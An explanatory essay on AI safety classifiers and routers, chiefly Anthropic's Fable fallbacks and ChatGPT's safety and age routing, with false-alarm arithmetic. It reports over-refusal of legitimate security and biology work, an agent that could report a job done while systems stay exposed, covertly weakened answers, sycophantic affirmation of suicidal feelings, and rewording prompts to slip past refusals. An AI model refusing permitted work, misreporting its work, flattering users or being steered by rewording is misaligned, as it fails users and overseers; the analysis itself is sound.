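At launch, Fable gave weaker answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development without notifying users, as Fortune (2026) reported. The only disclosure was a paragraph in a 319-page document, and researchers and developers objected within hours. Two days after the release, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 carried a correction notice about its description of this safeguard. Requests in this area now get a visible fallback, like those covered by the other safeguards.

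A user who gets a weak answer with no notice has no reason to reword the request or try another model. They may conclude the model isn't good at the subject or, worse, trust the answer.

### Guardrails written as scripts

Programmable guardrails follow the older intent-and-flow design more closely than Fable does. The best-known toolkit is NeMo Guardrails, which NVIDIA released in 2023 for businesses building their own assistants. Developers write its rules in a small language called Colang.

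A bank, for example, might not want its assistant to give investment advice. A developer defines a standard form called "ask for investment advice" and lists a few sample messages, such as "Should I buy gold?" They then write a flow, or short script: when a user asks for investment advice, explain that the assistant can't give any, and offer a list of qualified advisers. In the toolkit's original design, a new message goes through these steps:

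1. The program turns the message into a vector and finds the sample messages closest to it.
2. It puts those samples and their standard forms into a prompt, and a language model produces a standard form for the new message.
3. If a flow covers that form, the program takes the flow's next step, which may be a fixed reply, a question or a call to another program.
4. If no flow applies, the language model proposes a next step itself, with similar flows as examples.

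A standard form is the same thing as an intent. The sample messages serve the same purpose as the sample phrases that Alexa developers supply, and the first step resembles the bank call router's comparison of vectors. A flow is a dialogue script. As in the older systems, the developer has to guess what people will ask and how they will phrase it.

The main difference is that a classic intent classifier had to choose from its list or reject the request, whereas the language model can produce a standard form that isn't on the list and carry on the conversation. This largely removes the old problem of a caller asking for orange juice and hearing the same question again, but it also means a safety rule can miss requests it should cover. Somebody who writes "I've got £5,000 doing nothing, what would you do?" wants investment advice, but the model might label this "ask for an opinion", and the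 flow would never start. "How do you tax gold?" could also start the flow by mistake because it closely resembles the samples.

Developers can cover part of that gap with separate checks on each message and answer, for example by asking a language model whether a message breaks the company's rules. These checks are closer to Fable's classifiers, which have a fixed list of areas but no script, so Opus writes its own answer once it takes over.

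### The designs compared

Google's Gemini programming interface works more simply. According to Google's 2025 documentation, its filters estimate how likely content is to be harmful in categories such as harassment and dangerous content, and developers choose the level at which most of the filters block it. Because the filters act on the probability of harm rather than its severity, a mild insult can score higher than a subtle but dangerous instruction.

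ChatGPT's safety router and age prediction both classify the person more than the subject. The router began moving sensitive conversations to a different model in September 2025, and age prediction followed in January 2026. The table shows both as OpenAI first described them.

| Design | What it classifies | Span | What changes | Does the user know, and can they contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
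| Fable's biology and cybersecurity classifiers | topic, with some clues to purpose | everything the model reads, plus its answer | model | notice in the app; user can edit, retry or send feedback |
| NeMo Guardrails | kind of request | latest message, read in context | reply, next question or tools | depends on the developer |
| Gemini content filters | kind of harmful content | each request and answer | block | developer sees the category and can adjust most filters |
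| ChatGPT safety router | emotional distress and other sensitive matters | one message at a time | model, and so often the tone | ChatGPT names the model if asked |
| ChatGPT age prediction | likely age | account | rules on sensitive content | user can check the settings and prove their age |

How long a classification applies determines how long a mistake lasts. If a router judges each message afresh, an error may affect only one answer. A Fable user who is switched to Opus stays there until they change the model or start again. A wrong guess about someone's age can affect every conversation on the account until they correct it, so an account-level classifier can do more damage than a message-level one with the same error rate.

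The ways of contesting a label also differ in what the user must provide. Proof of age is new evidence that settles the question. Editing a message on Fable gives the classifier different words to judge, which may help a harmless user but doesn't show that they are harmless.

### Topic and purpose

A classifier can identify a request's topic perfectly and still provide very little information about why the person wants the answer.

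Vaccine research is a good example. Anthropic points out that to make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Suppose two people ask how to make a particular virus grow better in the laboratory. One is developing a vaccine and the other a weapon, but they type the same sentence. Bayes' rule shows what the sentence adds to what the classifier already knew:

odds of harm after reading = odds of harm before reading × p(words | harmful purpose) / p(words | legitimate purpose)

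The last part is the probability that a person with a harmful purpose would write those words, divided by the probability that a person with a legitimate purpose would. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. So if one in 10,000 people who ask about growing viruses means harm, classifying the question leaves that figure the same. Adding "I work on vaccines" barely helps, because a person who means harm can add it too. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

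A request's topic can even be misleading. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash in order to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A request from that project would look like a question about poison.

The August changes to Fable's biology classifier made it distinguish topics more precisely. Better rules and more training data can separate a question about someone's blood test from one about virology, because the wording and content differ, but they can't tell apart two virologists who ask the same question. Anthropic therefore let through more everyday health questions and clinical tasks but still sent dual-use research to Opus, whoever was asking.

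In cybersecurity, Anthropic has found features of a request that give some indication of its purpose. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the text programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form that most users receive. Defenders usually have the source code of their own systems, while attackers often have only the binary. In the formula, a request to search a binary has a ratio above 1. But Anthropic acknowledges that people also examine binaries for innocent reasons, and attackers can read any published source code.

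Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful uses of high-risk work such as penetration testing differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Neither can be reliably determined from the text of a request. Anthropic has begun to consider "account trust signals" when refining the classifiers for Opus 5 and 5.5, and it gives verified security professionals wider permissions. Another approach trains the model to judge whether its answer is safe, so it doesn't have to guess the user's intent.

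## What does the older record predict for safety by mode, and where does the comparison break?

Experience with phone routers and voice assistants suggests that safety classifiers will make most of their mistakes on harmless requests that resemble restricted ones, and that many of these mistakes will affect people in a few professions. Many users will reword their requests or leave, and developers will have to keep rewriting the rules. The comparison is weakest for users who hide their purpose, because callers nearly always wanted the system to understand them.

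### Five predictions

| Prediction | Basis in the older systems | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors gather at the edges of categories and fall on particular professions | Classifiers found near misses harder than unrelated requests | Toxicologists and security staff get no more false flags per harmless request than other users |
| Unforeseen requests land in the nearest restricted category | A closed list of intents gave almost any request a match | Flags on new subjects have nothing to do with how closely they resemble a category |
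| Users reword or leave | People changed a detail, asked for a human or dropped the task | People ask about a subject as often, and in the same words, after a flag as before it |
| Category rules need constant revision | TeliaSonera kept adding, splitting and merging its services | A classifier left alone for a year makes no more errors on new traffic |
| Unexplained switching costs more trust than explained switching | Users of a voice calendar were most frustrated by a failure they couldn't explain | People who later learn of a hidden switch trust the assistant as much as people who saw a notice |

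### Which harmless requests get flagged

A defender's question about malware can be almost identical to an attacker's. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a US college competition. All the prompts were legitimate, but the three models refused or gave only vague help on 12.2% of them.

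Refusal rates varied widely by task. They were 43.8% for system hardening (closing weak points before an attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, and zero for log analysis, which shares little vocabulary with attacks. Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest.

Those words didn't fully explain the refusals. The researchers tested several kinds of information as predictors of refusal, scoring each by how often it ranked a refused prompt above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Alarming words and claims of authorisation together scored only 0.572, while numerical summaries of the whole prompt scored 0.827. The models had also refused, on average, 32.7% of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of those closest to an answered one. The refusals seem to fall near the edge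 of a category, where computer security professionals work every day.

The study tested how three models from 2024 responded, not a classifier that switches modes, so its percentages are a poor guide to current products. The pattern is still what we would expect from the phone routers.

Newer results suggest that developers can reduce the problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 refused similar shares of toxin sequences (82.8% and 76.4%), but Sonnet 5 also refused 37.6% of benign sequences, compared with 6.6% for Opus 4.8. The smaller Haiku 4.5 didn't refuse any benign sequences, but it didn't refuse any toxins either.

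The prediction about unforeseen requests should be limited to those that share wording or subject matter with a restricted category. A phone router had to choose among its intents or reject the call, whereas a safety classifier can also label a request "ordinary". Most requests on subjects that nobody thought of should therefore pass as ordinary, including some harmful ones.

*Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic used to group similar conversations and compare the groups with its classifiers' flags. The classifiers had often flagged conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful, presumably because whoever wrote the rules hadn't considered the game. They had also flagged harmless programming questions about security or networking, and had missed many requests in a group asking for explicit content.

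*GLiGuard* (2026), a more recent classifier that sorts harmful content into 14 categories, made a similar mistake. The paper reports that it occasionally flagged ordinary questions about family gatherings or romantic interest, treating the mention of a sensitive subject as an endorsement of harm.

### How users and developers should respond

People are likely to reword flagged requests often, because rewording can work. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two prompts that ask for the same electrical details for igniting a fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the one that read like a technical specification and refused the blunter one. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on prompts with the same task but different apparent purposes, also found that minor paraphrases could change a model's behaviour.

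Users may learn to give less information. In the cyber defence study, models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, such as by saying the writer was on the defending "blue team", compared with 11.6% of other prompts. Differences between the tasks may explain part of that gap, but when the researchers removed the mention and kept the tasks the same, the refusal rate still fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely. A defender who notices this pattern may stop explaining who they are, and so look more like someone hiding their purpose.

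Software agents have fewer ways to recover than people do. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent handling a break-in could fail silently when a model refuses to help, and report the job as done while the system is still exposed. People can also take one kind of question to another company's assistant and keep using the first for everything else.

TeliaSonera revised its categories when its products and departments changed, but developers of safety classifiers also have to revise theirs when models gain dangerous abilities or attackers find new tricks. Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology restrictions within about two months of launch. Some of this was planned, since Anthropic had chosen to launch with almost all biology queries blocked rather than delay the release by weeks or months for a more precise classifier. Frequent revision therefore doesn't show that the original rules were careless.

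Detecting a change in traffic may be easier than deciding how to revise a classifier. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a monitor on four safety classifiers. The monitor raised an alarm after 91.5% of the changes in traffic and in 5.6% of matched streams where nothing had changed. But an alarm doesn't show which prompts the classifier should flag. In GLiGuard's test data, the classifier was arguably right to flag a notable share of the prompts counted as false positives. If people disagree about the correct label, some revisions will only move the complaints to a different group of users.

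The best-known case of hidden switching fits the prediction about trust. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected its hidden limits on AI development work to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised. The visible fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity stood to affect far more people, but in Goldman's report, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, complained only that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy".

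This was not a controlled experiment. Some critics objected to the restriction itself, since Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was limiting for others. The people quoted were also prominent researchers and commentators, not a sample of users. A better test would give two groups the same weaker answers, show a notice to only one, then tell everyone about the switch and compare their trust. The group without a notice may well be happier until it learns of the switch.

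### Why most alarms could be false

If harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

true alarms = 0.99 × 100 = 99

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

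share of alarms that are true = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

People tend to expect a much higher share because they overlook how rare the harmful cases were, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), explains it with the same proportions. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

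Catching more of the harmful requests barely changes the share of alarms that are true. A classifier that caught all 100 would add one true alarm. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alarms and raise the true share to 9%. Axelsson therefore called the false alarm rate the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins. In his example of a small network with two intrusions a day, a third of the alarms were still false at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, even if the detector caught every intrusion.

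*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes one such detector, built to catch attackers who misuse legitimate commands already on a computer. It raised far more false alarms than its builders had expected, and they traced the excess to the base rate. They still preferred extra alarms to missed attacks, provided that human analysts could sort through the alarms. An automatic fallback acts without an analyst's review, so the user immediately suffers the effects of each false alarm.

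*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma. Acting on every alarm is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. A fallback is one way to resolve this, because it is a fairly mild response to fairly weak evidence.

Small error rates also add up over a conversation. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.25% of harmless messages, and each message in a 20-message session has the same independent chance of a false flag. The chance of at least one is:

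1 − (1 − 0.0025)²⁰ ≈ 4.9%

About one session in 20 would be interrupted, although only one message in 400 raises a false alarm. That is close to the limit Anthropic gave at Fable's launch, when it said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. We can't infer Fable's false-alarm rate per message from this match without also knowing how long sessions are and how many of the flags are correct.

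Real false alarms probably aren't independent, because they depend on the subject and an earlier question stays in the conversation. Suppose instead that all of them fall on 5% of users, who have as many sessions as everybody else and see 5% of their messages flagged. The average is still 0.25% per message, but the sessions look very different:

| | False flags spread evenly | False flags on 5% of users |
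|---|---|---|
| Average rate per message | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Sessions interrupted, all users | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Sessions interrupted, affected users | 4.9% | 64% |

The overall session rate is lower in the second case, even though nearly two-thirds of one group's sessions are now interrupted. An average for all users can't test the prediction about professions and may even suggest the opposite result. Testing it requires separate rates for people such as virologists and security staff.

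### When false alarms are worth having

A developer may sensibly accept thousands of false alarms to prevent a few disasters. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, of which the calculation for Fable's safety margin was one case. Let p be the probability of harm, and C_fp and C_fn the costs of a false positive and a false negative. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging is better when p × C_fn is greater than (1 − p) × C_fp, or:

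p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a request is a 1/1,001 probability of harm, or about 0.1%. The classifier should therefore flag many requests that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

Across the million requests, the 9,999 false alarms cause a loss of 9,999 units, and the 99 true alarms prevent a loss of 99,000. The policy is well worth having, even with about 101 false alarms for every true one. So complaints about false alarms don't show that a safety classifier is badly designed, though similar complaints might show that a phone router is.

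The result depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the same classifier prevents 9,900 units of harm but causes 9,999, so the company would do slightly better without it. Nobody has measured this ratio for biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Two people could agree on how a classifier performs and still disagree about whether to use it, because one of them thinks a disaster would be ten times worse than the other does.

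High stakes can justify a wide safety margin overall without justifying every flag within it. Suppose 5,000 of the false alarms came from school questions about cell division, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Flagging them causes a loss of 5,000 units and prevents an expected loss of five. The policy as a whole still prevents more loss than it causes, but it would be much better if it let those questions through.

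The probabilities also have to be right, and a classifier's raw scores may be far off. Elkan shows how to correct them when harmful examples are more common in the training data than in real use. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful, but only one in 10,000 real requests is. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in the training mix. In real traffic, the odds are 9 × 1/9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. This is just below the 0.1% threshold, so the classifier should let the request through.

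The correction works only if the examples in each class resemble real requests of that class, which Elkan assumes explicitly. This assumption is doubtful for artificial training data, and more so for attacks nobody has seen yet.

### How a caller differs from a user

Callers wanted the system to understand them. In plan recognition, the study of inferring people's goals from their actions, this is called intended recognition. Goldman, Geib and Miller (2013), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, contrast it with keyhole recognition, where the system only watches someone act. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) adds obstructed recognition, where the person knows about the system and deliberately works against it.

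All of these situations occur in safety classification. A user who explains their job is helping the classifier. A virologist who just asks a question is closer to the keyhole case, because they want an answer and may not be thinking about the classifier. An attacker who disguises weapons work as vaccine research is obstructing it.

Recognising a hostile person's steps is easier than recognising their goal. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, note that earlier work assumed people weren't resisting plan recognition. Their method fills in steps a hacker may have hidden. In one example, the observer sees a break-in and then finds the computer's activity logs missing. The hacker must also have scouted the system beforehand and cleaned up afterwards. When the researchers allowed for up to three hidden steps, nine sequences fitted the evidence, and theft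 and vandalism were equally likely goals.

Hostile users strengthen the prediction of constant revision, because they can adapt to each new version. They also strengthen the prediction about edges, because developers will widen the safety margin to catch disguised requests. The prediction about rewording still holds, but rewording becomes a security problem. A phone company could welcome a caller's second attempt, but a safety team can't easily tell a frustrated chemist from somebody testing the classifier's limits. The older record offers almost no guidance on false negatives caused by deliberate evasion, because few callers had any reason to trick their way into the wrong department.

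The stakes also differ, since a misrouted call usually wasted a few minutes, while a missed request for help with a weapon could lead to many deaths. This strengthens the predictions about edges and unforeseen requests, because at a threshold of 0.1% even a slight resemblance to a restricted category may be enough to flag a request.

Current safety classifiers can read a whole conversation, while call routers typically judged one short answer at a time. This weakens the prediction about edges when the conversation makes the user's purpose clear. A request to explain malicious code looks different after an hour spent repairing a hospital's network. Campbell and colleagues recommend using longer context for this reason. Their prompts were single messages, so the bad results for stated authorisation don't show that longer context fails.

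An account's full history could reveal even more. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil, that someone reviewing an account may have hundreds of requests to go on. When Fable launched, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives.

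However, flags triggered by web pages and old files strengthen the prediction about unforeseen requests, because rule writers can't anticipate every document an assistant might read. On balance, longer context probably helps users whose history makes their purpose clear and hurts those who work with alarming material all day.

Finally, a fallback model still answers the question. Many users will find that answer good enough, which weakens the prediction that they will leave. The prediction is more likely to hold for specialists who chose the stronger model because their work needs it. A caller whom the router rejected usually reached a human operator who understood the request better than the machine did, whereas a flagged Fable user gets a less capable model that can't restore access to Fable.

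Fallbacks also lower the best threshold by making false alarms cheaper, even if the weaker model gives an attacker some help. Suppose a false alarm costs a quarter as much, and a caught request still causes 200 units of harm, compared with 1,000 for a miss. Flagging a harmful request then saves 800 units, and the threshold becomes:

0.25 / (0.25 + 800) ≈ 0.03%

This is about a third of what the threshold would be without a fallback, which strengthens the prediction about edges. Fallbacks also make the prediction about trust more important, because a company can replace one model with another without telling anybody, while a refusal is obvious.

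### Can text reveal intent?

Researchers disagree about whether a classifier can infer a person's intent from text well enough to decide what an assistant may do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the information it would need. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or file. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, while the harm is in a linked page that the model never sees. The model could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect safety measures inside models to miss real misuse and refuse innocent requests.

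They accept that models should sometimes refuse. Some content, such as sexual material involving children, is harmful whatever anybody does with it. In other cases, the answer depends on how much legitimate use a blanket refusal would block. Refusing all nude images may be a reasonable tradeoff, but refusing all emails clearly isn't. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagrees less than the two titles suggest. It objects to blanket statements and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system.

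Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI see a related weakness in training models to refuse according to apparent intent. They call intent "relatively subjective" and note that a request to exploit a particular software flaw could come from an attacker or a security tester. Their intent classifier labelled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. They prefer to judge whether the answer would make harm substantially easier.

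*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs the same questions with both harmless and malicious motives. One question is how to check somebody's academic achievements, which an employer or a stalker might want to know.

Other researchers think classifiers should pay more attention to intent. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that training a classifier to identify the user's intent improves its safety judgements under several training methods. The classifier summarises what the user is trying to do and labels the request harmful or safe. During some of the training, another model compares the summary with one written by a person. Campbell and colleagues also want models to analyse intent, because they think current models react to how closely a request resembles harmful material.

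Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "intent". One is the purpose a careful reader would find in the text. A classifier can learn to recognise that, which should prevent errors like the ones about dragons and family gatherings. The other is the purpose in the user's mind, which the text may not reveal. A human-written summary of a prompt is good evidence of the first, but it can't show whether the user was lying.

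Apparent intent is therefore useful for resolving everyday misunderstandings, but much less reliable for deciding whom to help with dangerous biology. OpenAI's policy still uses it in clear cases. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others.

Researchers would get better evidence by comparing classifiers' judgements with purposes they know independently. The cyber defence prompts allow part of this comparison, since every writer was a legitimate defender. A full test would also need requests from people with harmful aims who were trying to look legitimate.

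## What have safety routers done in service since 2025?

Safety routers have interrupted a small share of all sessions but much of the work in a few fields, and developers have revised them often. Some of the angriest complaints were about switches that users couldn't see. Most of the published figures come from the companies themselves and measure how often a safeguard was triggered, not how often triggering it was correct.

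### ChatGPT's sensitive conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send a conversation to a different model when the user seemed to be in acute distress. Users soon noticed that much milder messages also triggered a switch. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then described the trigger more broadly as "sensitive or emotional topics". The router judged each message separately, and users found out about a switch only if they asked which model was answering.

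Someone planning a funeral lunch might therefore get a reply about grief from the stricter model and one about food from the usual model, with no on-screen explanation for the change in tone.

A user called Lex tested the router and found that it often redirected harmless messages that were emotional or personal. It also redirected questions about ChatGPT's persona or awareness. Requests about possibly illegal things seemed to go to a second model. These tests show what could trigger the router, but not how often it redirected messages in ordinary use.

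The questions about awareness may be an example of a router assigning unforeseen requests to the nearest restricted category. They aren't signs of distress, but they probably come up in the same intimate conversations. Or OpenAI may have included them on purpose, because some users had become very attached to the chatbot.

In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after it made ChatGPT so flattering and submissive that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that mental health experts guided the routing, which should help calm conversations and point people to crisis services.

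OpenAI had been sending the messages to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By October, it planned to send them to the faster GPT-5 Instant instead for people who had chosen the automatic setting or a model without reasoning.

Many paying subscribers were furious that ChatGPT overrode their choice of model, and they could not turn the router off. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and said the model menu was now just theatre. Others found the switching patronising and thought it made protecting children harder to distinguish from restricting everyone.

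A low threshold is fairly easy to defend, because a miss could leave someone in crisis with a model that agrees with them, but the lack of a notice is harder to justify. OpenAI might have worried that a visible label would make a distressed person feel singled out, but it didn't give that reason in its October account. It also didn't report error rates for missed crises or unnecessary rerouting.

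### A router without a safety purpose

ChatGPT already had a router unrelated to safety, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. It chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, depending partly on how hard the request looked. The router failed for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

In December 2025, OpenAI withdrew this router from the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. Users on those plans then got the fast model unless they chose reasoning, while more expensive plans kept the automatic setting.

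Users can resent being switched to another model even when nobody is trying to restrict them. Some of the anger at the safety router was therefore probably about users losing control over which model they used.

OpenAI trained the GPT-5 router partly on when users manually switched models, since a user who overrides the router's choice has probably received the wrong kind of answer. A safety router can't rely on that signal, because harmless and dangerous users would both want the stronger model back.

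OpenAI could also give the choice back to users at little risk, because the worst result was a slow or weak answer. A company can't give users that choice over a safeguard against biological weapons, though it might over one that only makes ChatGPT's tone more careful.

### Adults in the teenage mode

OpenAI's age prediction places anyone it identifies as under 18 in a more protected version of ChatGPT. This version reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI set out the plan in October 2025 and began using age prediction in January 2026.

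When the system can't estimate someone's age with confidence, or has too little information, it treats them as a teenager and puts them in the restricted mode. Adults placed there must prove their age to leave it. Phone routers handled uncertain cases by repeating the question or passing the call to an operator.

There seems to be no published figure for how many adults this affects, but the number could be large. In a hypothetical example, 900 of 1,000 users are adults. If the system puts 95 of the 100 teenagers and 10% of the adults in the teenage mode, 90 of the 185 people in that mode are adults.

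adults in the teenage mode = 0.10 × 900 = 90

share of that mode who are adults = 90 / (90 + 95) ≈ 49%

The system would correctly classify 90% of adults and 95% of teenagers, yet almost half the people in the protected version would be adults. Counting complaints or age checks wouldn't give the true number of misclassified adults, because an adult who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets may never ask for anything the protected version restricts, and so never notice the mistake.

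### Fable's launch figures

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The same day, it reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions had involved no fallback, based on what it called early data. Most of those sessions presumably took place before the general release, so their users may not have been typical.

Fable had been in general use for three days when, on June 12, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1.

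Outside testers saw more fallbacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions.

These results can all be true if few people ask about the restricted subjects. If 4% of sessions involved biology or cybersecurity and all of them triggered a fallback, the overall fallback rate would still be within Anthropic's figure, but a virologist would hardly ever get an answer from Fable.

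Security professionals had the same problem. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told the trade publication CSO that Fable had automatically rerouted his routine work, including responding to break-ins, detecting attacks and basic forensics.

Lee's experience is a better test of the prediction about professions than the biology results. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology queries, so a flag on a harmless biology question followed the policy and is weak evidence of where a classifier makes mistakes. In cybersecurity, Anthropic was mainly worried about offensive work, and Lee was doing defensive work. But this is one expert's account, and it doesn't show how often others had the same experience.

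Anthropic later said it had expected the broad biology filter to frustrate people, but preferred that to delaying the release. The company's tests also suggested that Fable could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't find elsewhere, so missing a single dangerous request might be catastrophic.

*claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary posted on the LessWrong forum, defends this choice. It argues that users who object to being sent to Opus 5% of the time should compare that with using Opus all the time, because Anthropic was never going to release the model without safeguards. The writer still wants the rate reduced to 1% and then 0.1%.

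This argument is convincing for people outside the restricted fields, who got a better model sooner, but a virologist would have had Opus either way. It also assumes that being switched to Opus is no worse than starting there, which may not be true of long tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions users whose sessions stopped partway through after a harmless request triggered the safeguards. Nor does the argument show that the filter had to be as broad as it was.

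### The hidden limit on AI development

The safeguard that secretly weakened Fable's answers about AI development covered requests such as building the systems that train the most advanced language models or designing specialised chips. Anthropic originally wrote in its system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests, that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, preserved that wording.

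Anthropic worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker protection. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic explained in the system card that a classifier would also restrain developers willing to break those terms.

Critics objected both to how the limit was imposed and to the limit itself. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that restricting everybody else would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that the limit would hinder people working on AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

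By the next day, Anthropic had told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

The reversal answered only Lambert's complaint, because Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. Critics' reaction could have shown how much of their anger was about secrecy, but it is hard to interpret because Anthropic suspended the whole model two days after the policy update became public.

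### More coding requests flagged in July

Fable returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic warned that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate and promised to refine it later. Programmers therefore had to accept more false alarms three weeks after launch, so Fable's safeguards did not simply loosen over time.

In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that the community swore the model "was dumber" until an outside benchmarking company tested it. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, had not changed, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

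The confusion in July resembled the first day of GPT-5, when a broken router also made people think a model was stupid. It arose even though Anthropic had promised to notify users of each block. Some people may have overlooked the notices, or used other companies' products that didn't pass them on.

### The August biology rewrite

On August 7, Anthropic announced its rewritten biology classifier. In its own tests, it found about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products.

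In August, Anthropic applied the 85% reduction to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September its *Made with Fable 5.1* stated that the classifier fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Only the August figure includes fallbacks intended under the policy, such as a virology question sent to Opus.

The difference matters for judging the remaining fallbacks, because the same overall reduction can leave different numbers of false alarms. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks and the new one causes 150, an 85% reduction. If 100 of the original fallbacks were on dual-use research and the new classifier still catches all of those, false alarms fell from 900 to 50, or by about 94%, and a third of the remaining fallbacks would still be false alarms. If 140 were on dual-use research and the new classifier still catches them all, only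 10 of the remaining 150 would be false alarms.

The effect on total fallbacks depends on what people use a product for. If biology causes half of a product's fallbacks, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks reduces the total by about 43%. If it causes a tenth of them, as might happen in a coding tool, the total falls by only 8.5%. Someone who uses several of Anthropic's products might reasonably think the safeguards had greatly improved in one and barely changed in another.

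Constantin reports that the overblocking had become a running joke. Even after the change, one observer quipped that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The remark is poor evidence of how the classifier performed, but its example is a typical near miss, because reproduction is a school subject that shares vocabulary with laboratory biology.

The rewrite probably increased professionals' share of the remaining fallbacks, because it removed many flags on students and patients but kept those on dual-use research. Anthropic acknowledged that the remaining flags made Fable unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. By then, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5, a newer model than the earlier fallback, Opus 4.8.

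### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1. It told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards.

Part of this improvement came from a change in the rules. Fable 5 had blocked requests to look for security flaws in source code, but Fable 5.1 allowed them, so they stopped triggering the safeguard. Suppose there had been ten interventions in every 100 sessions, three of them on requests that the new rules allow. A 60% cut would leave four. Interventions on requests unaffected by the rule change would have fallen from seven to four, or by 43%. Users benefit from the whole 60% cut, but only part of it came from the classifier getting better at telling requests apart.

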